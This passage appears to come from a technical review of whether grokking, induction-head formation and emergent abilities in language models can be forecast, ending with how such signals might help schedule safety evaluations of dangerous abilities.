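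5. The accuracy of a constant guess, of a prediction from the settings alone and, if the signal uses held-out answers, of an alarm based on test loss.
6. The result on a changed training recipe, without refitting the threshold.
7. Predictions that the researcher registered before training the final test runs, preferably with a third party. Howe's registrations are time-stamped entries in the author's own public repository.

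A few negative runs can't establish a low false-alarm rate. If an alarm never goes off in five negative runs, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence. With 12 such runs, it could be as high as 22%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 negative runs with no false alarms.

That is feasible for networks this small. Xu estimates that repeating all the SCAN and Dyck experiments would take about 24 hours on one Apple computer, and Howe lists a single consumer graphics card as the hardware for the whole project.

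## Precursors of new abilities in language models

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and most pretraining runs go through that text about once. This removes the contrast between training and test performance that defines grokking. A network learning addition trains on the same sums thousands of times, so its training accuracy measures how well it has memorised them. A language model's loss on a page it is processing for the first time already measures generalisation, so researchers looking for grokking in pretraining have to decide what would count as memorisation.

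### Dating memorisation in a single pass

In the conference paper *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) claim to have found the first evidence of grokking in the pretraining of a practical language model. They studied OLMoE, a public model with 7 billion weights, using ten copies saved at even intervals between steps 5,000 and 1,100,000. They took texts from its training data and questions from standard benchmarks in maths, code, commonsense reasoning and chemistry.

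A text counts as memorised from the first saved copy of the model at which its loss is below a cut-off and stays within a small distance of its final value. Because a freshly pretrained model is poor at following instructions, the researchers briefly fine-tuned each copy to follow them before measuring generalisation. They dated generalisation on each benchmark question to the point from which the model kept getting it right. They then grouped texts and questions by date and paired the groups whose content was most similar.

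The researchers show four pairs of maths texts and questions. In one pair, the model memorised the texts at step 5,000 and answered the questions reliably from step 125,000, a delay of 120,000 steps. For texts memorised at steps 125,000, 245,000 and 370,000, the delays were 365,000, 370,000 and 485,000 steps respectively. The researchers call this local grokking because each group of texts has its own timetable.

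The delays are long, but "memorised" means something much weaker here than it does for modular addition. In a fuller preprint version, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), the same researchers tried loss cut-offs from 1.5 to 2.0 on the chemistry texts. A loss of 1.5 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 22%, and a loss of 2.0 means about 14%. A network that has memorised an addition table gives the right answer a probability of nearly 100%. Most of the texts whose memorisation is dated to step 5,000 can't have been memorised in the ordinary sense, since the model had completed less than 0.5% of its training by then. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other studies might count low loss on text the model has not yet seen as generalisation.

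The grouping method also produces some of the pattern. If a group contains only questions that the model began to answer reliably at step 490,000, its accuracy will jump at that step, even if accuracy over all questions rises smoothly. Each group of texts is also paired with exactly one group of questions. If there were a group of texts and a group of questions for each date, the delays over all pairs would have to add up to zero, so long delays for the early texts would mean negative delays for later ones. Four pairs that all start with early texts can't show whether generalisation usually comes second.

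### Tracking the routes through a model

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues suspected that, as the model generalised, the routers would start to send related texts to the same experts. They devised two ways to measure this using only training texts.

Pathway distance compares the experts a model uses for two texts. For each layer, the researchers rank the experts by how much weight the router gives them over the whole text, and keep the top ones until they account for 70% of the weight. They then list these experts layer by layer in a string such as 3,1,5-9,1. The distance between two texts is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other, so 3,1,5-9,1 and 3,1,7-9,1 are one edit apart.

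Pathway consistency concerns a single text. Each expert has a list of numbers that the router uses to choose it, and averaging these lists by routing weight gives one vector per layer. The formula is

C = 1 − average of (similarity between neighbouring layers / largest such similarity)

If the similarities between four successive layers are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the ratios are 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and C is 0.25. If all three similarities are 0.8, C is 0. A higher C therefore means more erratic routing, as the researchers note. But they also report that C rises with accuracy, and take this as a sign of smoother routing, so either the formula or the reported direction must be the wrong way round.

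Both measures tracked benchmark accuracy closely across the four domains, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.98 for pathway distance and 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency. The correlations for training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79, with the wrong sign in two domains. But these figures cover only the copies of the model saved after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, and the reported rank correlations are consistent with samples of about four to six copies per domain. With so few points, steady drift alone could produce correlations this strong. The training step number would probably also correlate strongly with accuracy, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

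Two checks ruled out simpler explanations. The distance between maths texts and code texts did not fall steadily, so the model was not just making all its routes more alike. Differences in how evenly the router spread its weight explained only about 6% of the variation in distance. In a separate model with 55 million parameters, both measures again tracked accuracy, without any fine-tuning.

Pathway distance would still be awkward to use as an early warning of generalisation. It starts low, because a new model sends most texts along nearly the same route, then rises and later falls. The same value can therefore come from a model that has learned almost nothing or from one that is generalising. Li and colleagues set no threshold and report no lead time. They offer the measures as a way to monitor current performance that takes little compute, which is closer to a nowcast than a forecast.

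### Phrases the model has and hasn't seen

In the preprint *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the changes in OLMoE came from pretraining alone, and that the study has no split between training and test examples. They built such a split from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In the pair "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", the key phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either phrase occurs word for word in the training text, the pair goes into the exposed group. Otherwise, it goes into the unexposed group.

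They trained a model with 60 million weights three times, for 2,000 steps each, and recorded when each group reached 80% accuracy (guessing gives 50%). The lag is how much later the unexposed group got there:

| Grammatical pattern | Lag in each run (steps) | Runs with a longer lag than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
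| Subject and verb, first set | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, second set | 300, 900, not reached | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is" with raising verbs | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

The comparison with chance comes from 1,000 random splits into groups of the same sizes. Muckatira and colleagues leave the second row out of their main analysis because it shows no lag. The "five grammatical phenomena" in their summary should therefore be counted as five of the six that passed their other filters. Those filters had already removed most of BLiMP's 67 sets, mainly because the model learned them too early or never reached 80% on them.

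Random splits show that group size alone doesn't explain the lag, but they don't show that exposure caused it. Phrases that occur word for word in about 200 million tokens tend to consist of common words, which a model learns sooner in any case. The groups are also based on exposure over the whole training period, so a pair whose phrase first appeared at step 1,900 counts as exposed even if the model had been getting it right since step 500. A better test would compare phrases made of equally common words and count only exposures up to each step.

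As an analogue of grokking, this study has a better split than the OLMoE study but a much smaller delay. The unexposed groups typically reached 80% between steps 600 and 1,100, so the lag was a few hundred steps during steady improvement. The model also had not fitted its training text, since its training loss was still falling at step 2,000, when the typical probability of the right token was about 2%.

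The underlying preference also rose gradually, rather than staying flat and then jumping. On the first determiner set, the grammatical sentence's average log-probability advantage rose from −2.34 at step 200 to −0.82 at step 400 and 0.57 at step 600, while accuracy rose from 17% to 72%. Someone tracking the advantage would have seen the improvement coming, though the researchers don't test it as a predictor.

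They also compared the model's internal representations before and after the unexposed group reached 80%. For each sentence pair, they subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's representation from the grammatical one's. The resulting vectors spread over more directions after generalisation, whereas representations in the small networks that grok arithmetic usually spread over fewer. Although the two measurements are of different things, a threshold based on falling spread could not simply be carried over from one setting to the other.

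### Induction heads and the heads that form before them

Learning to copy provides an event sharp enough to test a forecast, which both studies lack. As Li and colleagues mention, earlier researchers studied grokking in a transformer with 162 million weights learning to copy, and the circuit responsible for much of this ability appears abruptly in ordinary pretraining.

The circuit consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a text contains the name "Harlow Finch" and later reaches "Harlow" again. A model that has never met the name can still guess "Finch" by looking back. It does so in two stages:

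1. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "Finch" then carries a record that "Harlow" came just before.
2. When "Harlow" appears again, an induction head in a later layer searches for a position with that record. It finds "Finch" and raises the score of "Finch" as the next token.

The second stage relies on the first, which is a reason to expect previous-token heads to form earlier. This dependence also explains why an ordinary one-layer model can't learn this operation. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described the sudden formation of induction heads and argued that these heads are mainly responsible for a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Later studies attribute much of that ability to a different set of heads, so the formation of induction heads is best taken as a sign that the model has learned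 to copy.

Researchers detect an induction head with a prefix-matching score. They give the model a random sequence of, say, 50 tokens twice in a row. The score is the average share of the head's attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. The sequence is random so that the model can't predict it from anything it learned about language.

### Predicting the date from the training settings

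Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether anyone could predict the formation date before training starts. They trained language models with 50 to 350 million weights, added six public Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion, and dated formation to the point where the score begins to climb. Their equation is

training steps until formation = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

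where B is the batch size, the number of text chunks used in each step, and C is the context size, the number of tokens in a chunk. With 16 chunks of 1,024 tokens, the heads should begin to form after about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens the model has to read by 55%. The number of weights made no detectable difference.

The predicted and observed times at which the heads formed have a correlation of 0.986 when measured in tokens. This overstates the equation's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by B × C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million across runs. The correlation would have been high even if the heads had formed after the same number of steps in every run. The test on held-out models is a fairer guide, and there the equation usually explained 80–90% of the variation.

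Howe's measurements provide two further checks. The Pythia models were trained on batches of 1,024 chunks of 2,048 tokens, so the equation predicts that induction heads form after about 390 steps, or 0.82 billion tokens. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, the induction score was still only 0.019 at 1.07 billion tokens and had reached 0.93 by the next saved copy, at about 2.1 billion. The equation's prediction is therefore roughly 30% or more too early, even though the equation was fitted partly to Pythia models. Aoyama and colleagues also thought that OLMo, another public family, had probably formed its heads before its first saved copy at 4 billion tokens, but Howe found that the first OLMo generation still copied only weakly at 8 billion.

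The statistics of the training text do not enter the equation. They affect *whether* induction heads form, and how strong they become. Aoyama and colleagues varied two of them in 60 artificial data sets. Frequency, f, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the same chunk, leaving aside immediate repeats. Reliability, r, is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. The fitted boundary between models that form the heads and models that don't is

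r = 0.156 × f^−0.378

For induction heads to form, about 20% of repeated tokens must have the same continuation if half the tokens are repeats, and about 37% if a tenth are. These thresholds are approximate, since the heads did form when a tenth of the tokens were repeats and 30% of those had the same continuation. Repetition alone wasn't enough, because induction heads never formed, by this score, in artificial languages where each token was independent of the one before it.

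The equation is of limited use for forecasting a particular run because it predicts the same arrival time for any two runs with the same batch and context size, whatever happens during training.

### Thirty runs with the same settings

Howe tried to predict the differences that remain. The experiments, from the same single-author preprint as the grokking benchmark, used two-layer transformers and an artificial language with repeated passages. Thirty runs had identical settings but different random starts. Fifteen more were negative runs that could not learn to copy, ten because their language had no repetition and five because the model had only one layer.

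The ability counts as having emerged once the model's copy advantage reaches 2 at two evaluations in a row. Copy advantage measures how much repeating a random sequence improves the model's predictions, and a value of 2 means probabilities about seven times as high. The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10.

The alarm went off before emergence in all 30 runs, and it never went off in the 15 negative runs. It came between 825 and 1,125 steps before emergence, with a median of 975. Runs with earlier alarms almost always learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Xu's curvature alarm failed this test on SCAN and Dyck.

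An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came after emergence. Howe chose the loss threshold in hindsight, apparently because it ranked the runs well. A higher threshold might have given more warning but been less accurate, so 50 steps may understate how much warning the loss curve can give. The gradual improvement in copying before the jump was almost uncorrelated with when the jump came (−0.03).

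Howe used half of the runs to turn the alarm into a forecast window, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The window covered all 15 of the other runs, but with so few runs, its true coverage could be as low as 82%.

Emergence times in the 30 runs varied very little, from step 5,650 to step 7,400. Always guessing the midpoint, step 6,525, would have been off by at most 875 steps. Predicting emergence 975 steps after the alarm was off by at most 150. The signal therefore cuts the largest error by a factor of almost six, but that error was already modest, and the better forecast comes only when about 15% of the wait is left.

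### Blind tests and a language built to fool the alarm

Howe then fixed the rule, recorded it publicly and tested it on new set-ups. The first test used a wider model and a language with less repetition, and emergence fell inside the window in all ten runs. The second test used a different language, and emergence fell inside the window in nine of ten runs. Each test also included three negative runs, none of which produced a false alarm.

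The negative runs had been an easy test of the alarm, though. In the original language, the next token depended only on the current one, so without repetition a model gained nothing by looking at the previous token. Howe had expected the previous-token heads to form in those runs anyway, but they did not. Real text is a harder test, because the last two words together usually predict the next one better than the last word alone does.

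Howe built a language in which the previous token helps determine the next, so previous-token heads are useful even to a model that can't learn to copy. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. These heads are part of the copying mechanism, but their presence doesn't mean the rest will develop. Every forecaster failed on the modular-arithmetic runs for the same reason.

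The combined alarm requires both a signal from the previous-token score and an early, partial improvement in copying at the same evaluation. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs, whereas the early improvement alone was misleading in two of the ten runs where copying did emerge. The combined alarm also put those ten runs in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe specified the combination before running the test, which makes the result more convincing than if the combination had been chosen afterwards. According to the preprint, two earlier attempts to build such a language had failed.

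Even with no false alarms in ten runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%. Howe describes the rate as certified on 33 negative runs, which would lower that limit to about 9%, but most of those runs are the easy kind and do little to test the alarm.

### An alarm at 84% of the way

A fixed lead of about 975 steps held in both blind tests because the changes made in those tests didn't alter the pace of training much. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and emergence became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. In both of these cases, a forecast of 975 steps would have been more than 1,200 steps too early.

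The gap was more stable as a proportion of the time to emergence. Across 80 runs, including those with the combined alarm, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of that time. The middle half of the runs lay between 82.5% and 86.5%, and the full range was 73.9% to 89.8%. Howe therefore replaced the fixed lead with a multiplier, which predicted emergence at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, within a window of 1.11 to 1.36 times. In a third blind test, at a learning rate that had not been used to derive the rule, emergence fell within the window in all five runs.

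Howe calls this a scale-invariant law and says its cause is unknown. A simple possibility is that a lower learning rate slows every part of training by the same factor, so every milestone still comes the same fraction of the way through. The third test changed only the learning rate, so it can't distinguish this explanation from one specific to induction heads.

The batch-size result is also hard to reconcile with the equation from Aoyama and colleagues, which implies that halving the batch size adds only 29% to the number of steps. If the alarm still came about 84% of the way to emergence, emergence in these runs took more than twice as long. The artificial language may explain the difference, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on either rule in settings very different from those that produced it.

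The multiplier also makes the forecast much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,000, the choices are:

| Forecast | Window | Width (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the original 30 runs, ignoring the alarm | 5,650 to 7,400 | 1,750 |
| Fixed lead after the alarm | 5,825 to 6,125 | 300 |
| Multiplier | 5,550 to 6,800 | 1,250 |

At the original settings, the final rule predicts a range only slightly narrower than the range seen in earlier runs. The rule is more useful when the pace of training changes, because the old range and the fixed lead both fail in that case. But the evidence for this is limited to one new learning rate and five runs.

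Public models support the order of events, but their checkpoints are too far apart to test the timing. Howe found that previous-token heads appeared before copying in three model families. In the second OLMo generation, the heads were present at 1 billion tokens and copying was not, but the next checkpoint was at 21 billion, so copying could have emerged anywhere in between. In all five Pythia models that Howe examined, copying emerged between the same two checkpoints. One of these models later lost part of the ability, and its induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A forecast of when copying first emerges would not have covered this loss.

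## Limits as an early warning of capability changes

When forecasting copying, Howe knew which ability to look for and which circuit formed before it, could train models that never learned to copy, and could recalibrate the alarm when the training settings changed. The developer of a large model would need the same advantages but usually has only one full-size run.

### Trying to forecast a dangerous ability

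Suppose a developer wants to predict when a model in training will become able to write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw in other software. The developer first needs an exact definition of the event, such as a success rate of at least 10% on 100 programs that the model has never seen. The 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but writing such a definition is feasible. The main drawback is that the forecast can cover only abilities that somebody thought to list.

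The next step, finding a precursor, is where the method fails. To write an exploit, a model has to read code, notice a flaw, work out which input would reach it, and write a program that supplies that input. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor and that finding one takes interpretability research. Copying probably helps with all of these tasks, but it emerges far too early to serve as a warning, since the Pythia models could already copy before 1% of training was complete.

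The developer could instead search for any internal measurement that changes before the exploits start to work. That search needs comparable runs in which the ability never appears. Howe suggests creating them as for copying, by removing the data the model would learn the ability from. Removing all text about security flaws might not be enough, because the model could piece the ability together from ordinary programming knowledge. Removing all code would prevent this, but the resulting model would differ from the real one in so many ways that almost any measurement could differ between them.

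Small models sometimes provide better negative runs without any blocking. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten Pythia models of each size that differ only in their random seed. On a simple repetition task, some of the smaller models never learned to give the right answer, and the others learned it at different points in training. Most tests of grokking signals lacked such matched failures. But at 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten models learned the task, so negative runs become scarcer as models grow.

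Even with a precursor and negative runs, the alarm would have to keep working despite changes in the data, the optimiser and the scale. Howe's final rule for copying predicts the event at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. If the rule also worked for exploits, an alarm on day 60 of a 100-day run at a steady pace would put the event between days 67 and 82, which would give the developer useful warning. An alarm on day 80 would put it between days 89 and 109, so the developer wouldn't know whether the ability would appear before training ended. Howe also leaves open whether those proportions depend on the architecture or the ability, and advises recalibrating after any change that could alter the pace of training. Recalibrating requires a set of finished runs, which the developer doesn't have at full size.

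### Ten tokens, all or nothing

If an ability only seems to appear suddenly, a developer might not need an internal precursor to predict it. This debate began with comparisons between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it.

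Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

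| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then shoots up. A small test makes the jump look sharper still. On 100 questions, a model at 50% or 60% per token would probably get none right, so it would seem to lack the ability entirely. (The independence assumption is false for real models, as Schaeffer and colleagues say, but it gives curves of the right shape.)

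"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in capability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer was four or five digits long. When the same outputs were rescored by edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

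Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tests use those rules. More convincingly, the jumps they examined in LaMDA, a Google model family, disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice score with one based on the probability of the right option. They claim only that some of the published sudden abilities are artefacts, not that every sudden ability is.

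### Jumps that survive a change of score

One reply is that the smooth score may measure the wrong thing. If a model adds 3,512 and 4,306 and answers 1,818 instead of 7,818, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 6,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar problem on a word-unscrambling task. As models grew, their edit distance improved at first and then levelled off, and it was only weakly related to whether they got the word exactly right. The smooth curve of edit distance would have given a forecaster little idea of when the model would start solving the task.

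Some jumps also remain under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines saved copies of models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on C-Eval, a similar benchmark. The probability the models assigned to the right option, like their accuracy, started to improve only once their pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for jumps can miss obvious ones. For example, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size fall below the cut-off.

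Scoring is an even less plausible explanation for differences between random seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same model was trained repeatedly on addition and tested on longer numbers than those in the training set. Although the score was continuous (the loss on the worst token in the answer), the runs fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly between good and bad. If larger models are more likely to land in the good cluster, the average over many runs will rise smoothly with size, but a developer who trains one large model will get a result from one cluster or the other.

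Boaz Barak, one of the researchers who found hidden progress on parity, points out in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) that many real tasks require every step to succeed. An exploit with nine correct steps out of ten usually does nothing, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, even if gradual improvement causes it to jump.

A capability can also be hard to forecast even when its underlying cause changes smoothly. Suppose a developer predicts that the next model will get 90% of tokens right, give or take three percentage points. For a ten-token answer, the success rate could then be anywhere between 25% and 48%. For a 100-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 97% to 99% raises the success rate from 5% to 37%. Even to calculate this, the developer has to know how the task breaks down into steps, which Barak thinks people often won't know until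 a model has solved it.

### Whether grokking is a scoring artefact

The ten-token argument doesn't apply to modular addition, because the answer is a single token. Accuracy can still hide steady progress, as it did in Levi and colleagues' linear networks. But in Power and colleagues' division run, the test loss got worse for most of the plateau, so replacing accuracy with this standard continuous score would have made the network look further from generalising.

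The measures that did improve gradually, such as restricted loss, came from examining the network's internals. Barak compares this pattern to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height is close to a metre. For grokking, as Nanda and colleagues conceded, nobody has a general way to tell what level such a measure must reach before the network generalises.

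The jump in performance would still be real even if a smooth precursor were found. A network that gets most unseen sums wrong at step 20,000 and nearly all of them right at step 40,000 has become useful in between, even if something inside it was changing gradually.

### Forecasting from smaller models

An alarm within a run is meant to predict when the model being trained will gain an ability. Another approach is to predict a large model's abilities before training it. This requires smaller models that show at least a trace of those abilities.

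Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, look for that trace by sampling answers to each question until one is right, up to 100,000 attempts. If the first success comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 40,000. They then fit

success rate = e^(−c / N^α)

where N is the number of weights, and c and α are constants for the task. Suppose a model with 100 million weights succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one with a billion weights succeeds once in 100. Minus the logarithm of the success rate has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. Under the formula, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in size, which gives success rates of 10% at 10 billion weights and 32% at 100 billion. An ordinary test of 100 questions would probably have given the smallest model a score of zero.

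One study used models with up to 1.5 billion weights to predict the performance of one with 2.4 billion. Its best-known forecast, on the programming benchmark HumanEval, was off by 0.05%. The study's more detailed method produced that forecast and three others, which were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. These are good forecasts, but the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest, and it succeeded at most 6% of the time on any of the tasks.

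On five of eight tasks that involve following unusual patterns in a prompt, performance improved faster than the formula allows. A forecast based on the small models would have been too low, which is the worse error for a safety warning. Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of reasoning steps can't explain this, because the hardest step increasingly holds back the whole chain. Drawing on Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, they suggest instead that a model contains several circuits for the same task, and that one that starts slowly but grows faster eventually takes over. They fitted this explanation only to finished curves and call their own test of it superficial.

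Their method also requires that guessing almost never works, which rules out multiple-choice questions. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, deal with models that do no better than chance. They found that training such a model briefly on the task makes the ability appear earlier, at a higher pretraining loss. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They fit

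loss at which the ability appears = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of training examples, and k, α and C are constants. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without the extra training.

Copies of a model with 3 billion weights were enough to predict the pretraining loss at which the ability would appear in models with 7 and 13 billion. The forecast was within 0.1 of the actual loss on all four benchmarks. On two of them, it could be made from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear, but the other two required about half.

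The margin of 0.1 can cover a wide range of model sizes. In a separate forecast for a hard programming benchmark, Snell and colleagues predicted that LLaMA 2, a model family from Meta, would start to succeed at a loss about 0.15 below that of its largest version. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with 325 billion weights, compared with 70 billion in the largest version. Nobody has been able to check that forecast.

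Snell and colleagues' approach could also work within a single training run. They found that models of different sizes perform about equally well when their pretraining loss is the same, so a developer could fine-tune copies of a half-trained model to predict what the finished one will do. The developer would not need to know which circuit produces the capability, but for exploits they would need perhaps a few hundred worked examples. The false-alarm rate is unknown because the method was tested on four benchmarks that larger models had already learned.

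In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far ahead such forecasts can reach. They measured how often Pythia models solved maths problems within a given number of attempts, then used models trained with less compute to predict the results of the one trained with the most. Forecasts based on compute were reliable only when the models used to make them had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. For up to 100 attempts per problem, the error then settled at about 10% of the logarithm of the success rate. For a true rate of 1%, the forecast would fall between about 0.6% and 1.6%.

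A relation based on the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution was more stable. Its constants hardly changed even when it was fitted to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. But the final forecasts were no better overall, and the formula needs the large model's probability as an input, so someone would have to predict that probability separately or measure it during training.

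OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a longer-range forecast. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI predicted performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but for abilities that those smaller models already had. Hu and colleagues add that OpenAI didn't disclose its method and acknowledged that it still couldn't predict some abilities.

### Abilities that arrive after pretraining

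A perfect forecast for pretraining would still miss some abilities that appear later. Developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. This changes the data, the loss and often the learning rate at once, so a warning signal calibrated on pretraining would have to be tested again. A better prompt or a tool, such as a program that runs the model's code, can also add an ability without changing any weights, so no measurement of the weights could give warning of it.

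Repeated attempts can have the same effect. Suppose a model writes a working exploit once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who tries 20 times will almost certainly conclude that it can't. But an attacker who tries 1,000 times with the same model has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can run each attempt to see whether it works.

Snell and colleagues' results raise a similar problem. Their small models performed at chance when prompted and above chance after brief training on the task. The researchers don't know whether that training speeds up the learning of a new ability or brings out an existing one. If the ability already existed, an alarm based on prompted performance would go off when the ability became easy to use, which could be long after someone could have used it by fine-tuning the model.

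### Deciding when to test

The best reason to continue this work is a use for which the signals can be much less reliable. Thorough tests of a dangerous ability can take experts days, so evaluators can't run them on every saved copy of a model. They could use a quick measurement to decide when to run an extra test. A false alarm would lead to one unnecessary test, and if the measurement missed a change, the regular tests would still run on schedule.

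Wang and colleagues intend their log-probability residual for roughly this purpose. They ran all their experiments on one laptop graphics card. A signal used this way can be a nowcast rather than an advance warning, because the aim is to test the model soon after it changes.

The alarm would still have to be more useful than spending the same effort on more frequent scheduled tests. Suppose evaluators test a model every ten days during a 100-day run. An ability that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for five days on average. Adding five tests and spacing them all evenly would cut that to 3.3 days. If the evaluators instead save those five tests for alarms, find the ability within a day in 80% of cases, and catch the rest on the regular schedule, the average delay is 1.8 days. If alarms lead them to the ability that quickly in less than about 42% of cases, more frequent scheduled tests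 are better. Wang and colleagues' rule gave a timely alarm in four of ten grokking runs (40%) across both of their sets of seeds.

For some abilities, evaluators could skip the search for a precursor and track the probability the model assigns to correct solutions, as Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues did for maths. A developer could collect 100 exploits written by experts and measure the probability of each one under every saved copy of the model. This takes far less computing than sampling thousands of attempts. It would miss a model that had learned to write exploits in its own way, because most flaws can be exploited with many different programs. Evaluators would therefore have to keep testing on the regular schedule even when the measurement showed no change.
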